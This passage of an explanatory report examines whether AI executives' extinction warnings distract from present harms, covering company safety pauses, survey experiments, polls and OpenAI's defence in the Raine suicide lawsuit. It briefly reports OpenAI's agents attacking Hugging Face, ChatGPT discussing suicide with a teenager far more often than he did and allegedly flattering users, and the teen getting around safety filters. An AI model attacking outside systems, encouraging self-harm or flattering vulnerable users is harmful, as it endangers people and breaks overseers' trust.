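| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | August 2026 | Two weeks of part of its training | Hardly; the public has OpenAI's word |
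| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its strongest models | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days of its most valuable research | Hardly; the public has OpenAI's word |
| Anthropic admits METR | Announced 15 October 2026 | Little money, but some control over what the public learns | Yes, METR publishes its findings and can object to removals |
| OpenAI admits four groups of assessors | Announced 16 November 2026 | Less, because it limits their scope and time | Partly; the assessors publish, and Apollo Research can describe its limits |
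| Anthropic postpones training its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 or later | At least six weeks, perhaps half its lead | METR probably can; the public cannot |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the next | Announced 30 November 2026 | A few days of progress per model | METR probably can; the public cannot |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November 2026 | Sales of newer models, while Fable 5.2 stays on sale | Yes, customers can see what is on sale |
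| Anthropic moves over 100 staff to safety and security | Autumn 2026, still under way | Scarce experts who would have built new models | METR probably can; the public cannot |

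## Do the warnings draw attention from harms that companies dispute today?

The pauses and evaluators of autumn 2026 are meant to prevent disasters that have not yet happened. During the same months, OpenAI's lawyers were answering families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's suicide. Some critics argue that when executives talk about extinction, legislators and the public pay less attention to the harm AI does now. If this distraction critique is right, AI companies may not need to dispute the evidence of present harm as cigarette makers did, because fewer people will be looking at it.

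### The motive and the effect

Kayser-Bril made the critique in April 2026 for AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making in Europe. Cigarette makers responded to unwelcome evidence by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead talk about future threats, which makes discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information seem minor and lets the companies claim that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them.

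Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, took a similar view in a 2023 essay for the magazine Undark. He reasoned that a company sacrifices much less by warning of a hypothetical danger than by repairing the damage it already does. He expected work to prevent extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, and he expected addressing biased systems, lost jobs and energy use to take staff and money that shareholders would rather not commit.

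Calo's estimate fits the 2023 extinction statement, which committed its signers to nothing, but it fits 2026 less well. The law that Amodei proposed in November would let the government stop a company's training runs, which would be a much greater burden than a workshop. Congress has not passed it.

Both writers make one claim about what the executives want and another about what the warnings do. Calo thinks most of the signers are sincerely afraid. His argument doesn't depend on their motives, because money and attention are finite, and he points out that the signers themselves asked for the prevention of extinction to be a "priority".

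Kayser-Bril is more suspicious. He writes that in 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to derail plans for a high-speed train in California. He thinks the tactic worked again ten years later, when Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models and then ignored it. But the hyperloop is evidence only about Musk, and few people at the leading developers signed the moratorium letter. Kayser-Bril himself thinks the chief executives more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than conspired.

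### Europe in 2023

Kayser-Bril's main evidence that the warnings had an effect comes from the European Union, which was negotiating its AI Act when they began. He writes that the European Commission's 2021 documents did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech, and seconds later she praised the "voluntary rules" that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months after that, by Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

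He is right that politicians were discussing extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, mentions discussions of it that year in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Von der Leyen was quoting the executives almost word for word, so their influence on her is easy to trace.

It is much harder to show that this weakened the law. When OpenAI lobbied for lighter European rules in 2022, the year before the extinction statement, it played down the risk of its model, so it evidently did not need talk of extinction to make its case. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act also had no duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, but the version the EU adopted in 2024 did. Fear of future dangers may have led the EU to add them.

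The timing also has a simpler explanation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the distraction argument premise by premise and suggests that ChatGPT came first, and that the interest and investment it attracted made more people worry about where AI was heading. But the paper grants that executives could well distract from present harms if they resist regulation while recommending self-regulation. In Kayser-Bril's story, von der Leyen's praise for voluntary rules fits this best.

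Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

### Do people who read about extinction worry less about other harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critique in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

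One group of participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

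The table shows the effect of reading about extinction. The adjusted P-value accounts for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (adjusted P below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
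| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

People who read about extinction took it a little more seriously. If anything, they also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

Only the result in the last row favours the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by almost half a point out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect did not appear in the third study, although that study had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the difference. A slight distraction is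 therefore still possible, but one as large as the second study suggested is unlikely.

These participants read a few headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards. Someone who has heard chief executives talk about extinction since 2023 has been exposed to far more warnings. The polls of September 2026 are a rough check on the effect of greater exposure, because they followed weeks of alarming news. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

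Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. Neither poll had a control group, but both are hard to reconcile with the claim that the public has forgotten every risk except rogue AI.

### How legislators spend their time

The experiments measured worry, so they don't test most of Calo's argument about finite money and attention. Even if people can worry about two things at once, a committee that spends a hearing on one has less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

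Members of Congress responded to talk of catastrophe in September 2026. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* notes that until then much of the backlash against AI had concerned jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Within about a day of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine first" and Representative Ted Lieu revived his proposal for an AI kill switch. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses the race with China, said guardrails were needed.

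To show that the warnings distracted these legislators, a researcher would have to find hearings and bills on other harms that the legislators dropped. Counting the hearings and bills on catastrophe and those on other harms, before and after the major warnings, would be a better test than any survey.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their complaints are mainly about violence, suicide, bad medical advice, delusions and children's data. The complaints also quote OpenAI's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa brought a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI's disclosure about future dangers thus gave the states' lawyers more material for suits over present harms.

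In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, argued that it would be reckless to look only at present harms and also reckless to ignore them, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. The states did what he advised, though their aim was to win a lawsuit rather than to settle the argument.

### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, in the first case of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people who loved him and encouraged him.

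Fortune (2025) reports that Raine's conversations with ChatGPT began with homework. By December 2024, Raine was telling it about suicidal thoughts. It sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as being about self-harm.

OpenAI answered in a court filing on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but wrote that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Press reports of the filing give four main arguments:

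- ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.
- He had told the chatbot that he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used it.
- He broke the terms of use, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm, and deliberately got around the safety filters.
- The terms tell users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

Both sides' numbers can be true. A chatbot can refer a user to a helpline 100 times and still talk about suicide far more often than the user does. The two sides dispute whether the referrals were enough and how the rest of the conversation affected the teen. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says OpenAI released the model involved, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

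Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes OpenAI's lawyers as blaming, among other things, "unforeseeable use" of the product. That phrase is hard to defend. OpenAI had plainly foreseen this use, since it had written a rule against it and built software to detect it. But the phrase may be there only because lawyers often list every possible defense in their first answer to a lawsuit.

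OpenAI published a gentler statement on the same day. It said that the parents' complaint had quoted selectively from the chats and that the full transcripts had gone to the court under seal, LexisNexis reports. The seal protects a dead teenager's privacy, but it also means that the public knows the conversations mainly through extracts that each side picked.

### When does a legal defence become manufactured doubt?

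Lawyers separate general causation, whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it did so in a particular case. OpenAI reportedly disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, which is a question of specific causation, and it can do so without claiming that chatbots never endanger anyone. Cigarette makers disputed both kinds of causation for decades.

Where a company makes its arguments also matters. In court, the family can answer each argument, and a judge can order the company to hand over documents. The Tobacco Institute spoke mainly to the public, and an ordinary smoker who read its statements could not answer them or obtain internal documents. A company has a right to defend itself, and treating every defence as manufactured doubt would condemn innocent companies along with guilty ones.

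OpenAI would be acting like the tobacco companies if it paid researchers to dispute that chatbots can harm vulnerable people, hid what its own staff had found, or used the resulting uncertainty to hold off regulation. The filing is not evidence of any of these. Such evidence can come out through lawsuits, as many of the cigarette makers' internal documents did. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated cases in California, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

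Still, OpenAI's argument about its terms of use uncomfortably resembles the cigarette makers' argument to juries that smokers had chosen to smoke, which the jury in Rose Cipollone's case largely accepted. Both arguments put the responsibility on the user, who in OpenAI's case was 16.

The defence only slightly supports the distraction critique, because almost any company would contest a suit over a death, whether or not its chief executive had ever mentioned extinction. OpenAI's statements to customers before anybody sued are more revealing, and the eight states' complaints centre on them. The states accuse the company of assuring people, especially parents, that its products were safe when it lacked good grounds for saying so. Bernard and Hendrix add that the complaints cite whistleblowers as a reason to think OpenAI knew better.

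The courts have not yet ruled on these claims. If the states prove them, OpenAI will have warned the public about superintelligence while reassuring parents about the chatbot their children use. The argument that such warnings set AI developers apart from tobacco companies would then fail for present harms, even if it held for extinction.

### Do people believe the warnings?

Many Americans share AI executives' stated fear without trusting the executives. In the Quinnipiac poll published on 30 September 2026, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% must hold both views.

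*Politico* surveyed at least 2,000 adults that month and asked more directly about motives. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 22% saw a very small chance or none. The hype critique has persuaded a sizeable minority, but most people have not dismissed the danger.

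It is less clear whether the warnings persuaded anyone. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. But Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found that 63% thought so in February, before the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down. The two questions were not identical, because Pew also reported that 16% of its sample were not sure. Even so, most of the unease predated the autumn's warnings.

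YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups could hear the same warnings from executives. Donald Trump has called the growing concern a hoax, but the poll does not show whether that is why concern did not grow among conservatives.

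People can also believe in a danger without wanting to do something about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters around the beginning of June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all respondents, 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, so only about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI among their top two issues.

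Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see little connection between extinction and their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that the public becomes more concerned when it hears about jobs, relationships and mental health.

This suggests a better version of the distraction critique than the one Hoes and Gilardi tested. Warnings of extinction may frighten people without moving them to act, whether or not they reduce concern about other harms. That would suit a company that wanted to look responsible and avoid new laws. But the June survey came before the events that alarmed Congress, and by the end of September, 86% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development.

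None of these polls compared responses to the same warning from different people. A good experiment would show one group a warning from a chief executive and another group the same words from a scientist with nothing to sell, then ask both how dangerous AI is and what the government should do. The closest evidence we have is Coxon's resignation. Amodei and others had been telling Axios much the same for years, but Coxon's posts drew 142 million views on X and set off the calls for regulation in Congress. Unlike the executives, he had just given up his job. Washington was also still rattled by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which may account for part of his audience.
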